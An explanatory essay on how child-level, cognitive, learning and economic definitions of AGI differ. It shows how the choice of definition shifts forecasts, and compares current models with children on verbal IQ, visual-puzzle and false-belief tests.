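# Child-level and economic definitions of AGI, and how the choice changes forecasts

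## What a definition of AGI has to settle

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means, roughly, a machine as intelligent as a person across the range of things people use their minds for. Researchers agree on little beyond that, so the same system can be AGI under one definition and far from it under another.

People can agree about everything GPT-5 can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI, because they define AGI differently. OpenAI released GPT-5, a large language model (a program that learns to predict the next word from huge quantities of text), in August 2025. Two years earlier, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford had written in an essay that AGI was already here, because language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. "We got AGI when we started to have language," Agüera y Arcas told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is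 imminent*. By that definition, GPT-5 qualifies without further testing. A team under Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety instead compared GPT-5 with a well-educated adult across ten mental abilities, and it scored 57 percent, according to Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) applies several definitions of AGI to the claim that current systems qualify because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held under definitions based on task performance, but not under those based on psychological testing or learning efficiency. It could not be judged under the economic definitions because there was no evidence on whether the systems were replacing workers. One person chose the definitions and did the scoring, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the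 result is a worked example rather than a measurement.

### Where the term came from

Mark Gubrud, then a graduate student at the University of Maryland, used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper about future arms races. He meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed," that reason with general knowledge, and that could replace a person in essentially any industrial or military operation. He cared that they could run a mine, pilot an airplane or plan a battle without a human operator, and did not require them to be conscious.

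Few people noticed the paper. The term spread from a second, independent coinage around 2002, when the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were looking for a title for a book they were editing on broadly capable AI. Shane Legg, a former employee of Goertzel's who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence." Goertzel had first wanted "Real AI" but thought it too provocative because narrow AI is real AI too, as he said in MIRI's *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013). He writes in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he passed over "Strong AI" because it unfairly implied that other people's systems, such as the chess program Deep Blue, were weak, and because philosophers already used it for a claim about whether machines have minds.

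The term AGI was meant to contrast with narrow AI, meaning systems built for a single task. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, recalls in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that the name appealed to researchers who felt projects like Deep Blue had drawn the field away from its original goal. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, heard it as a put-down of everybody else, and she points out that the work on games later helped advance machine intelligence.

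A term can stay vague if it only has to distinguish one research program from another. Goertzel early on defined AGI as a system able to solve "a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts," and Kahn objects that this doesn't specify which problems or which contexts. It also doesn't specify how well the system must solve them. Musser explains that generality and level of intelligence are separate dimensions, since a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Many people now use "AGI" for something high on both, which researchers usually call superintelligence.

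### The choices behind a definition

Anyone who uses AGI as a finish line has to make several decisions, and most people who define it make some of them without saying so.

A definition of AGI has to specify a reference human, the person the machine should match. In a 2025 interview, Legg described AGI as an agent that can do "the kinds of cognitive things that people can typically do," which leaves open which people. In March 2026, Google DeepMind researchers, including Legg, proposed a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. Others choose a child, or the best professional in each field. These options don't fall in a simple order from easiest to hardest to match. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley, observes that young children learn fast and flexibly but plan poorly over the long term, so a machine could match an adult at planning and still fall short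 of a four-year-old at learning something new. Gopnik also denies that general intelligence exists at all, in people or machines.

The set of tasks that AGI is expected to perform has shrunk. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky expected a machine that would "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics." Mitchell says common definitions dropped physical tasks and kept what a person can do at a computer once it became clear that robots would keep struggling with physical objects. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* describes a further narrowing to economically valuable computer tasks. A program without a body could meet these later definitions but not Minsky's, because it couldn't grease a car.

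A definition must also set a threshold for how well the machine must do a task and what share of tasks it must do that well. OpenAI's charter sets the share at "most" economically valuable work. METR's *AGI*, a short overview from an organization that measures the abilities of AI systems, sets the threshold at expert-level performance on the "vast majority" of non-physical work. The DeepMind researchers require at least median human performance in all ten mental faculties on their list.

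These differences matter mainly because current systems are uneven, far above people on some tasks and below them on others. Suppose a system scores 130 on seven abilities and 40 on the other three, where 100 is the human median. Its average is 103, so it passes a test of average ability but fails one that requires at least 100 on every ability. Improving its seven strong abilities would not help it pass the second test.

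The conditions of the test can matter as much as the threshold:

- Cost. ARC-AGI is a set of puzzles with colored grids in which the test-taker has to work out a hidden rule. François Chollet, who created it, estimated that OpenAI's o3 model spent about $30 on each puzzle in an efficient mode and about $3,000 in a less efficient one, as Science News reported in 2025.
- Tools. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on the interactive successor, ARC-AGI-3, with a standard harness (the software around a model that gives it memory and a way to act). With a harness that preserved the model's reasoning between requests it scored 99.9 percent. Both figures are in the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026).
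- Training. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, holds that a truly intelligent system should not need to read the entire internet first. A person who accepts that condition can reject a system whose test scores are perfect.
- Time. METR includes projects that last months, which rules out a system that answers any single question brilliantly and loses the thread by the second week.

Finally, a definition can refer to what a system can do, how widely people use it, or how it affects the world. According to press reports that Kahn cites, a 2023 contract between OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI as technology that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. Profit depends on prices, competitors and customers as well as ability, so one system could qualify as AGI while an equally capable one did not. The related term "transformative AI" means AI that changes society on the scale of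 the industrial revolution, whatever its abilities.

### Capability, deployment and transformation

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND Corporation report, presents the options for this last choice as three successive stages. Capability comes when a system with the ability first exists, probably inside the company that built it. Deployment comes when people have built that ability into widely used products or ways of working. Societal transformation begins when the effects on productivity, labor markets, national security or international relations become measurable on a significant scale.

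A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs before 2045 can both be right, because they are dating different stages. The length of the gaps between stages is uncertain. The RAND researchers point to the electrification of American factories, where sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after the first adoption. They also doubt that AI will follow this precedent, because companies can distribute software over the internet almost at once, ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, and a sufficiently capable system might help with its own rollout. Electrification shows that a long lag is possible, but it can't be used to estimate the lag for AI.

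The stage also affects what a government should watch. A dangerous ability can do harm before many people have access to it, so governments have to base safety measures on capability, but they can wait for signs in the economy before acting on labor and education. Sarma and colleagues note that participants in 2024 wargames recommended very different policies depending on how they defined AGI and how much time they believed they had.

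### Four kinds of definition

Most definitions of AGI fall into one of four kinds. Child-level definitions count a system as AGI once its general ability is about that of a child. Cognitive definitions compare the system with adults across a set of mental abilities or non-physical tasks. Learning definitions measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills, regardless of how many it already has. Economic definitions compare the system with human workers at economically valuable work.

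Ranking these definitions from easy to hard, with the child-level one as the easiest, works only in part because they do not all measure the same thing. Aguilera Briones observes that two people may both say "human-level" while one measures finished tasks and the other measures how efficiently a system learns, and that the system can then improve a great deal by the first measure and hardly at all by the second.

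### What a forecast states

A timeline forecast consists of an event, a probability and a date. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers by AI Impacts, the event was high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), defined as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The researchers' combined forecast was a 50 percent chance of HLMI by 2047 and a 10 percent chance by 2027. Headlines usually report only the 2047 figure, which may lead readers to conclude that the researchers had ruled out the 2020s.

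A forecast can just as easily be quoted with the wrong event. Language models drafted most of the RAND report under the direction of researchers, who say they checked every reference, but one passage attaches the HLMI results to the wording of an older survey. That wording requires machines only to carry out most professions as well as a typical human, a much lower bar than HLMI, which requires them to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A reader who took the date from that passage would have the correct year but would apply it to the older survey's definition.

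Many forecasts also depend on a condition, such as investment in AI continuing at its present pace. Adding a condition can shift a forecaster's date even if her opinion hasn't changed. Suppose she gives AGI a 40 percent chance of arriving by 2050 and an 80 percent chance by 2100. Her even-odds date is then between 2050 and 2100. If she is asked to assume that AGI arrives by 2100, the chance that it arrives by 2050 rises to 40 divided by 80, or 50 percent, and her even-odds date becomes 2050.

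That even-odds date is her median. "Median" can also mean the middle answer in a group. If five forecasters name 2028, 2031, 2040, 2060 and 2150, the group's median is 2040, while the average is about 2062 because of the one distant answer. Survey researchers prefer medians because extreme answers affect them less, but medians also hide the spread, since the median would still be 2040 if all five forecasters had said 2040.

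A forecast needs resolution criteria, which are written conditions for deciding whether the event has happened. In March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, when an AI might start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion. Huang replied that it could do so already, and added that "you didn't say forever." As Fridman worded the question, a company worth $1 billion for only an afternoon would count. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage were more careful. They listed ten quite different tasks and proposed that success at eight or more would be strong evidence of generality.

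Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus, where many people submit predictions, have to define "AGI" by criteria a referee can check, and these are usually narrower than what most people mean by the word. Narrower definitions are easier to meet, and Sarma and colleagues think this probably makes the platforms' dates earlier than those from expert surveys with broader definitions, even when the forecasters hold the same view of the technology.

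## The argument that a child-level system is already AGI

The argument for a child-level definition of AGI starts from the fact that people don't need a profession, or even a full education, to be intelligent. It has four steps:

1. Humans are the standard example of general intelligence.
2. Children are humans, and they have general intelligence.
3. A definition of AGI that excludes children confuses generality, which is a matter of range, with expertise, which is skill in a particular field.
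4. So a machine with a child's general ability is AGI.

No well-known researcher has made this exact argument. Several people have defended other low thresholds for AGI, and others have proposed building machines that begin like children, but they were arguing for different conclusions.

On its own, the argument shows at most that children have general intelligence. Extending it to machines requires two further assumptions, both of which critics dispute: that whatever is enough for general intelligence in a person is also enough in a machine, and that "AGI" means only general intelligence in an artificial system.

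### Whether children have general intelligence

In a February 2026 Comment in *Nature*, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and his colleagues Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued that current AI is generally intelligent. According to *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a report on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, they treat humans as a clear case of general intelligence and a pocket calculator as a clear case of its absence. They concede that any exact threshold is arbitrary but say people can recognize the clear cases without one. Gopnik's view that general intelligence does not exist, even in people, would undermine the first step of the child-level argument. Chen and his colleagues set that view aside as too far removed from most discussion of AI.

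Kenny Easwaran, a philosopher who commented on the report, doubts that they can dismiss it so quickly. Generality has an exact meaning in computing. A universal Turing machine can carry out any computation that any other Turing machine can, given a description of that machine. Easwaran suspects that people who talk about "general" intelligence borrow this idea without showing that intelligence works the same way. He still accepts that people are more general than thermostats and calculators. The child-level argument depends only on that difference, because it uses people to define the term and doesn't require their abilities to be unlimited.

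Children seem to qualify in the same informal way. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel, Bach and colleagues, 2011) observes that a young child's ordinary day combines perception, movement, conversation, problem solving and imagination. Adams and colleagues thought the chess program Deep Blue and the quiz-show program Watson lacked the common sense of a typical five-year-old, although both had beaten human champions.

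A standard that requires only "a child's ability" could refer to any of several stages of development. In the psychologist Jean Piaget's account, children under two learn to search for hidden objects, those from about two to six learn to represent things in words and pictures, and those from six to adolescence master basic logic and arithmetic. Reasoning about hypothetical events comes later.

Psychologists designed intelligence tests to compare children with others of the same age, so the tests don't determine which age a child-level standard should use. The original intelligence quotient was a child's mental age divided by her actual age, usually multiplied by 100. A six-year-old who performs like a typical eight-year-old has an IQ of about 133, while a twelve-year-old who performs like a typical ten-year-old has an IQ of about 83, even though the twelve-year-old can do more. A machine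 has no comparable age to divide by, so a usable child-level standard has to name an age and compare the machine's actual performance with that of children that age.

The premise that children have general intelligence is doubtful for the youngest children. A newborn can do almost none of the things that people cite as evidence of general intelligence. Anyone who considers her generally intelligent must be judging her by what she will be able to learn rather than by what she can already do.

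### Generality and expertise

Some definitions confuse generality with expertise. If AGI must be able to do anything any human can do, it must do physics as well as Einstein. No individual meets that standard. In an article by Erika Johnson of the University of California San Diego, Chen similarly complains that people expect AGI to know everything and solve every problem, although no person can.

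However, a definition can exclude children without confusing generality with expertise. Most adults have no training in bookkeeping, so it would be fair to compare a machine with a median adult who has had a month of training. A six-year-old would still be a poor bookkeeper after the same month. Both started without expertise, but the child also lacks abilities that develop with age, such as planning and reasoning about hypothetical cases. The objection therefore applies to definitions that require the best human performance in every field, but not to those that require what an ordinary adult could learn.

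Another objection is that the achievements people hoped for from AGI, and the dangers they feared, depend on abilities that most adults lack, let alone children. Few people make scientific discoveries, and people don't worry about losing control of the world to a machine with the abilities of a six-year-old. On this view, a definition that most humans meet doesn't describe what people were discussing, and a reader who has heard for years that AGI might kill everyone will misunderstand an announcement that it has arrived under that definition.

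Defenders of a low threshold reply that those dangers already have a name, superintelligence, which is also the title of Nick Bostrom's book about them. They worry that with a high threshold people will keep saying "not yet" while systems become dangerous. But *Turing cycles* (2026), a short blog reply to the *Nature* Comment, points out that many people already use "AGI" to mean superintelligence, and that the term brings to mind science-fiction characters such as Commander Data. It argues that Chen and his colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as if the second term had no such associations. The child-level argument also ignores these associations when it assumes that AGI is nothing more than general intelligence in a machine. Speakers can avoid the confusion by stating their definition, but headlines usually won't repeat it.

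A machine's abilities may be uneven, though both sides tend to imagine them all at about the same level. Suppose that matching a child requires a score of at least 40 on each of ten abilities, where the median adult scores 100. A machine might already score 130 on nine of them when the tenth reaches 40. It would then meet the child-level standard, but its effects could be far greater than a child's because it would already exceed most adults in the other nine abilities.

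### Performing like a child and growing up like one

People have two reasons for considering a child generally intelligent. She can already do many different things, such as talk, follow a story and guess what someone else is thinking. She can also learn to do many more, which over twenty years may include most of what adults do. The child-level argument has a performance version, based on the first reason, and a growth version, based on the second.

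Two tasks that Adams and colleagues proposed for a virtual preschool show the difference between testing performance and testing whether a machine can benefit from teaching. In the first, Ben puts a red ball in a red box while Sam is watching, then moves it to a blue box after Sam leaves. The machine has to say where Sam will think the ball is. In the second, the machine has to learn to build a structure out of blocks, and it passes if it learns faster when a teacher adds spoken instructions to examples and rewards.

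A machine could do well on tests of performance and badly on tests of learning, or the reverse. A fixed program might match a six-year-old on every task and never improve. A machine that began like a newborn would fail every test of performance but might eventually become a physicist. The argument fails if children count as generally intelligent because of what they will learn, but a machine counts as AGI because of what it can already do.

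### Turing's child machine

The growth version goes back to a proposal by Alan Turing. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) discussed how to build a machine that could play the imitation game, now known as the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass as human in typed conversation. Turing thought this would take no more than about a billion binary digits of storage, and he could write about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, sixty people working every day for fifty years would write about 1.1 billion digits if they threw nothing away, so Turing wanted a faster method.

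Turing suggested simulating a child's mind instead of an adult's and then educating it. He reasoned that an adult mind is the product of its state at birth, its education and its other experience. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets, so that programmers could easily write something like it. They would try to teach one child machine, see how well it learned, change the design and try again. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the experimenter's judgment replacing natural selection. He expected it to be faster than evolution because an experimenter who found the cause of a weakness could choose a change that might fix it.

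Turing wanted to teach the machine through language as well as through rewards and punishments, which each convey at most one yes-or-no answer. At five answers per letter, teaching it a thousand-letter poem would take 5,000 of them. The machine would not need legs, or perhaps even eyes, because Helen Keller's education had shown that teaching can succeed as long as teacher and pupil can communicate with each other. Turing had taught a few things to a simple child machine of his own, but he considered his method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

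None of this supports the performance version. Turing wanted the child machine as a route to an adult mind, and he hoped that machines would eventually compete with people "in all purely intellectual fields." *A Roadmap towards Machine Intelligence* (2015), a later proposal for a child machine that communicates in natural language, misstates part of his plan. It says Turing thought sixty programmers would spend fifty years writing most of the child machine. Turing gave that estimate before he introduced the child machine, as his reason for looking for an alternative.

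Current language models were not raised the way Turing imagined. Drechsler and Plump (2026), in *Formal Raising*, explain that developers first give models broad abilities and only later adjust their behavior. They discuss a recent proposal, "model raising," which would present the training material in a deliberate order, as the experience of a single learner, and teach values from the start. Gonçalves (2024), in *Passed the Turing Test*, accepts that today's models can pass as human in conversation, but notes that Turing had in mind machines modeled on the low-energy human cortex and raised like children. A different upbringing doesn't show that a machine lacks a child's abilities, though, and the growth version depends on whether the machine can continue to learn.

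Adams and colleagues quote Turing's suggestion in their roadmap, which grew out of a 2009 workshop, and they too treat childhood as a stage on the way to AGI. They arranged possible tests by stage of human development. The tests include attending preschool, taking a grade-school reading course, taking a high-school class, and having a robot make coffee in an unfamiliar house, which they thought a ten-year-old could do after a week of practice. They placed full human-level AGI at the adult end and adopted the computer scientist Nils Nilsson's goal for it, which is machines that can learn the jobs people do for pay. They would call good results in half of the areas of competence on their list "very substantial progress" toward AGI. They would consider a machine that completed preschool a milestone, but not AGI.

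Whether the child machine or the educated adult counts as AGI can change a forecast by many years. Turing assumed, as a first approximation, that a child machine would take about as much work to educate as a human child. Suppose someone builds one in 2030 and its education takes 15 years. A forecaster who counts the child as AGI will give 2030 as the date, and one who waits for the adult will give 2045, even if they agree about everything that happens in between.

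### Whether a machine has to keep learning

A child who can't do long division will probably learn to do it in a few years. Developers usually fix a language model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, before releasing it, and using the model doesn't change them. On the growth version, this could disqualify a model that outperforms every child.

A model can still use new information in the text it is working on, and its harness can save notes for later. Readers of *AGI is Here*, a February 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, disagreed about how much this achieves. One thought saved notes, skills and groups of cooperating models already provided a weak form of continual learning. Another thought language models' limited ability to learn continually came from their design, so making them larger would not fix it, and a good solution might take six months or six years.

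Defenders of the performance version can deny that general intelligence requires continued learning. David Duffy, another commenter at Daily Nous, compares language models to people with Korsakoff's syndrome, a disorder that impairs memory, and does not think that such a deficit rules out general intelligence. This defense is reasonable for a model that already has an adult's range of abilities, but weaker for a child-level model. An adult with Korsakoff's may keep much of what she learned over decades, while a model that stopped learning at a six-year-old's level would have only a child's abilities.

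Learning speed raises a similar problem. Children learn many concepts from a few examples, whereas language models need enormous amounts of data. In the *Nature* Comment, Chen and his colleagues answer that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given standard plays just as well as one who took one. That is a good answer if the question is how well a system performs, but it does not help the growth version, where a machine that needs a million examples for every new concept would be a much poorer learner than a child who needs five. Elisa Freschi, a philosopher who commented on the report, also thinks the size of the difference suggests a different process, with babies recognizing patterns and language models relying on the amount of data.

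Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, considers the ability to work out how to do something never learned before central to AGI. In his view, a long list of existing skills is no substitute. By this standard, a toddler who works out how to open a gate shows an ability that a model reciting memorized answers does not. One reader of *AGI is Here* cited Byrnes's view while denying that language models are close to AGI.

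The objection applies mainly to the performance version, and even there only if the tests leave out unfamiliar problems. A defender of the growth version can agree with Byrnes about the kind of ability AGI requires but disagree about how much of it is necessary. Some defenders of low thresholds complain that he requires this ability at the level of a human genius, which would exclude almost all people. Opening an unfamiliar gate may be enough to show that a system is not narrow, but it is little evidence that the system could found a new science.

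### "Baby AGI" and "minimum viable AGI"

Some people who favor a low threshold use the term "baby AGI" for a system that can solve unfamiliar problems at a level well within the human range, even if it is below average. Despite the name, they don't compare the system with a child of any particular age. On the same scale, "weak AGI" reasons about as well as an average person but may lack long-term memory, perception or the ability to keep learning, and "strong AGI" can do everything the average person can do on a computer.

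In 2025 a proponent of this scale thought that baby AGI already existed, starting with either GPT-4 or an early reasoning model (a language model trained to work through problems step by step). A system can qualify as baby AGI if it is good at new problems, even if it forgets everything afterward. A child-level standard that covered the whole range of a child's abilities would be harder to meet.

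*AGI is Here* proposes another low threshold. Its author, who describes himself as a 25-year veteran of debates about AGI, gives four criteria that he thinks he would have named in 2018:

- The system can think, including about new problems.
- It can plan, including actions that nobody has thought of before.
- It can achieve goals, including intermediate goals that it sets for itself.
- It is flexible enough to make a meaningful attempt at most tasks a human can do.

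He considered it hard to deny that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3, which Anthropic and OpenAI had released earlier that month, met the first three. The fourth was debatable because the models could not make a peanut butter sandwich, but he blamed the equipment and software around them more than the models. He called this "minimum viable AGI," meaning AI just general enough for the label to be reasonable. It did not need continual learning, complete perception or a body.

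The fourth criterion requires only an attempt, so a system could meet it and fail at many of the tasks. The author also relied on his experience of using the models as programmers, where he thought they surpassed a junior engineer. That is evidence of skill in one profession but does not show that the models have the range of a child, and readers replied that their ability dropped sharply outside coding. Another reader argued that a system is narrow if it cannot do every computer task that a typical human can. The author replied that he wanted to alert people to how far the technology had come and was not trying to define AGI rigorously.

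Another reader defended the vagueness with an analogy he had heard from the philosopher Toby Ord. Hikers climbing into a cloud can't say exactly when they entered it, but at some point they need to rope themselves together. The analogy shows why a threshold may be useful without being exact, but not whether people should start taking precautions at "minimum viable AGI".

### The Comment in *Nature* and its critics

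Of these positions, the *Nature* Comment "Does AI already have human-level intelligence?" has the most developed argument. Chen and his colleagues start from a common informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. They look for breadth across fields such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and for depth within each. They do not require a system to be perfect, master every field, think as humans do or surpass them.

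Johnson describes three levels of evidence that they use. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The next includes gold-medal results in olympiads and solving doctoral-level problems in several fields. The highest is revolutionary discovery, which very few people achieve. They conclude that the best language models have reached the first two levels. As Chen puts it, "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too." (LLMs are large language models.)

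Like the child-level argument, the Comment uses humans as the standard example and judges machines and people by the same criteria. But it does not depend on the claim that a child's ability is enough. Much of its evidence concerns performance that most adults could not match, so a reader could accept its conclusion and still reject the child-level standard.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting at Daily Nous, objects to judging intelligence by behavior. In principle, an enormous table could list a suitable reply to every possible typed input. A machine that looked up its replies in the table would behave intelligently, but he thinks nobody would call it intelligent. We know something about how a person produces the same behavior, and Maudlin thinks it is reasonable to use that knowledge. The Comment had already argued that we credit other people with intelligence without looking inside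 their heads.

Maudlin's table shows that a system can produce the right output without being intelligent, but it leaves open whether language models work like tables. Cameron Buckner, another philosopher in the discussion, points to experiments in which researchers altered a model's internal activity and found evidence of something like an algorithm.

Vannacci (2026) makes a related objection in *AI and the human mind*, a reply in *Nature*. People formed the concept of intelligence from the human case, and they cannot fully explain how the human mind works. They do know, in general terms, that language models work by predicting the next word. Vannacci thinks this mechanism explains the models' behavior without attributing intelligence to them. Bergen, who co-wrote the Comment, says in Johnson's article that nobody has a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged. Even a complete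 account might not settle whether the models are intelligent, since a full explanation of the brain would not show that people are unintelligent.

A longer reply, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, compares language models to pigeons. In a classic experiment, pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from those without, even when the pictures were new, but this did not show that they could reason flexibly about anything else. The reply also cites a study in which language models and people rated the reliability of news sources. They often reached the same verdict by different criteria, and the models remained confident when people held back because the evidence was weak. This is good evidence of a difference, but the researchers found it by examining behavior, so it supports better tests more than it supports giving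 up on behavior as evidence. Tech Policy Press' *The Illusion of AGI or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* argues more broadly that behaving as if intelligent is not the same as being intelligent, especially when companies build systems to produce the language that people treat as evidence of intelligence.

Other critics think the Comment chooses a standard that favors AI. A contributor to *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a discussion on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, notes that Chen and his colleagues don't require AI to match specialists in every field because no human could. But no human has a language model's memory, data or energy supply either, and he would expect a person with those resources to do at least as well. He suggests comparing machines with people who use the same amount of energy and space. Chen and his colleagues regard efficiency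 as separate from intelligence, so they would not accept this test.

Embodiment makes comparisons with children particularly difficult, since much of what a preschooler can do involves moving around and handling things. The Comment argues that intelligence does not require a body, since people would consider a disembodied alien communicating by radio intelligent, and Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not reduce his intelligence. Daniel Story, commenting at Daily Nous, finds this hard to reconcile with a definition that refers to almost all human cognitive tasks, some of which involve movement. Will Conner adds that Hawking had a body and pursued goals of his own. On agency, the Comment compares language models to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when someone asked a question. Conner thinks the Comment dismisses agency too quickly, because forming new goals in unfamiliar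 situations, as children constantly do, may be part of what makes intelligence general.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also accuse the Comment of redefining AGI, which they say originally required robust competence in new situations. They find language models too unreliable, too dependent on human help and too weak at long tasks to meet that definition. Young children would also fail some of these standards, since they are often unreliable, depend on adults and plan poorly. The reply's economic evidence is even less suited to judging a child-level claim. They cite studies finding that AI could reliably perform only a small fraction of the tasks in typical occupations, but a six-year-old could not perform most of those tasks either.

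## How current AI systems compare with children

To test whether a machine has a child's ability, researchers must choose which children and tasks to use, then give the same tasks to the children and the machine. In 2008 the roboticist Rodney Brooks listed challenges for AI that included the language of a four-year-old and the social understanding of an eight-year-old. A machine might meet the language challenge years before the social one.

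### ConceptNet's verbal IQ

Ohlsson, Sloan and colleagues (2015) mention Brooks's list as background in *Measuring an Artificial Intelligence System's Performance on a Verbal IQ Test*. They tested ConceptNet, a collection of common-sense facts that MIT researchers had gathered from web users, on the verbal half of a standard intelligence test for children aged four to seven. ConceptNet stores each fact as two concepts joined by a relation, for example that a fawn is a deer. A companion program compresses the facts into a table of scores, so that a query returns whatever is most strongly associated with it.

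A psychologist normally reads the questions aloud to a child, but ConceptNet could not accept them in that form, so the researchers wrote a few hundred lines of code to translate them. For "Why do we put on sunscreen in summer?" the code dropped "why" and kept "put sunscreen" and "summer." It then searched for the highest-scoring fact about a cause, use or motive and returned "used for box."

An IQ score depends on the test-taker's age, and ConceptNet has none, so Ohlsson and colleagues scored the same answers against several ages. Its verbal IQ was 100, which is average, when they treated it as a four-year-old, 88 as a five-year-old, and 72 as a seven-year-old.

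ConceptNet's result also depended on which parts of the test were counted. On a scale where the average four-year-old scores 10, it scored 13 for both explaining words and naming what two things have in common, but only 7 for both identifying an object from clues and answering common-sense questions, such as why people shake hands. The rules let an examiner calculate the IQ from three of the five parts. ConceptNet's best three put it ahead of 79 percent of four-year-olds, and its worst three ahead of only 21 percent.

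The real test questions are secret, so the published examples of the system's errors come from practice questions that the researchers made up. When asked where food goes when you swallow it, the system answered that it goes to the refrigerator. When the clues described an African animal with a mane and then a big yellowish-brown cat, its five best guesses were dog, farm, creature, home and cat, in that order. It gave "blue" as the color of almost everything until the researchers added a special routine for colors. Children also make many mistakes on this test, but usually not of this kind.

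Ohlsson and colleagues rejected the conclusion that ConceptNet had the verbal abilities of a four-year-old. A short test works for children because their abilities tend to develop together, so a child who can explain a lot of words can probably also explain why people shake hands. ConceptNet had the vocabulary but lacked the common sense. When a system's abilities are this uneven, a child-level score on one test is weak evidence of how it will do on another.

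In 2015 the researchers knew of no system that could reliably explain why we wear sunscreen, why it is bad to put a knife in your mouth, and what to do about a strange grown-up lying in the street, though they thought an average eight-year-old could. Current chatbots answer all three easily, and researchers looking for a gap between machines and young children now use tests based on pictures.

### Visual puzzles

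*BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) contains 388 visual puzzles that require very little language. Some involve following a tangled line from one end to the other, counting the blocks in a stack, or matching an object to its shadow. Twenty children at each of ages three, six, ten and twelve had one 45-minute class period to do a 20-puzzle version. Sixteen adults with university degrees did the full set and got 94.1 percent right.

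When the study came out in January 2026, the best model was Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which scored 49.7 percent on the full set. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 34.4 percent and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2 percent. On the short version, Gemini was the only model that consistently beat the three-year-olds. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily* gives average scores of roughly 40 percent for three-year-olds, 45 percent for Gemini, 65 percent for six-year-olds and 88 percent for twelve-year-olds. The short version has 20 puzzles, so Gemini solved about one more than the average three-year-old and four fewer than the average six-year-old. All the children came from a single school, and Chen and colleagues warn that others might do better or worse.

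In one puzzle, three tangled lines connect a plastic cup, an old newspaper and an apple core to three trash bins. Gemini described the cup's line in words, bend by bend, but switched lines at a crossing and ended up at the wrong bin. Chen and colleagues think that models turn a picture into something like a verbal description and lose the exact shapes. The scores fit this explanation. Gemini got 67.9 percent on patterns that follow a logical rule, which is easy to put into words, but 20.5 percent on counting blocks in a stack where some are hidden. Adults scored 100 percent on both.

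Scores have risen quickly since then, at least for models that can write and run Python code while they work on the puzzles. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model and published scores for several models tested this way.

| Test-taker | Help | Score on the full set | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | None | 49.7% | Chen and colleagues |
| Kimi K3 | Python | 85.7% | Kimi (2026) |
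| GPT-5.6 Sol | Python | 88.9% | Kimi |
| Claude Fable 5 | Python | 90.5% | Kimi |
| Adults | None | 94.1% | Chen and colleagues |

Much of the improvement seems to come from visual tools. In *ResVision* (2026), the AllSpark Team found that Kimi K3 scored only about 55 percent without them, and 80 to 82 percent with a method that enlarges the picture and lets the model zoom in on parts of it. Enlarging a picture adds no information, so to find out why it helped, the team showed another model, Qwen 3.8-Flash-Next, rows of 6 to 20 objects. The model counted them correctly at least 93 percent of the time when they were well spread out, and never when they were most crowded. Yet a simple classifier could read the correct number from the model's internal representation of the picture every time, so the model had encoded the number but could not always use it.

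Whether current models see as well as a six-year-old therefore depends on the help they are allowed. Kimi K3 scores about ten points below the six-year-olds without help and well above them with it. Letting the model zoom in seems fair, because a child can lean closer to the page. Letting it use Python is harder to justify, because a program can count shapes or follow a line in place of the model.

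The comparison is also rough because the children did 20 puzzles while the newer models did 388, and neither Moonshot nor the AllSpark Team tested any children. Moonshot reported its own results on a test that some of its employees helped create. The puzzles have been public since January, so developers may have trained later models on similar ones.

*LEVANTE-bench* (2026) compared models with a much larger sample of children on six tasks, testing 1,547 children aged five to twelve in three countries. Even the best models struggled with mental rotation and with matrix reasoning (finding the missing piece in a grid of patterns). More capable models were more like children in which tasks and questions were hard for them. On several tasks, though, smaller models made mistakes more like those of younger children. Improvement in models does not simply match children's development from year to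 year.

### Other people's beliefs

Children usually learn between the ages of four and six that other people can hold false beliefs. The standard test is a story such as one in which Ben moves a ball while Sam is out of the room. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, reports that GPT-4 solved about as many of these problems as six-year-olds do.

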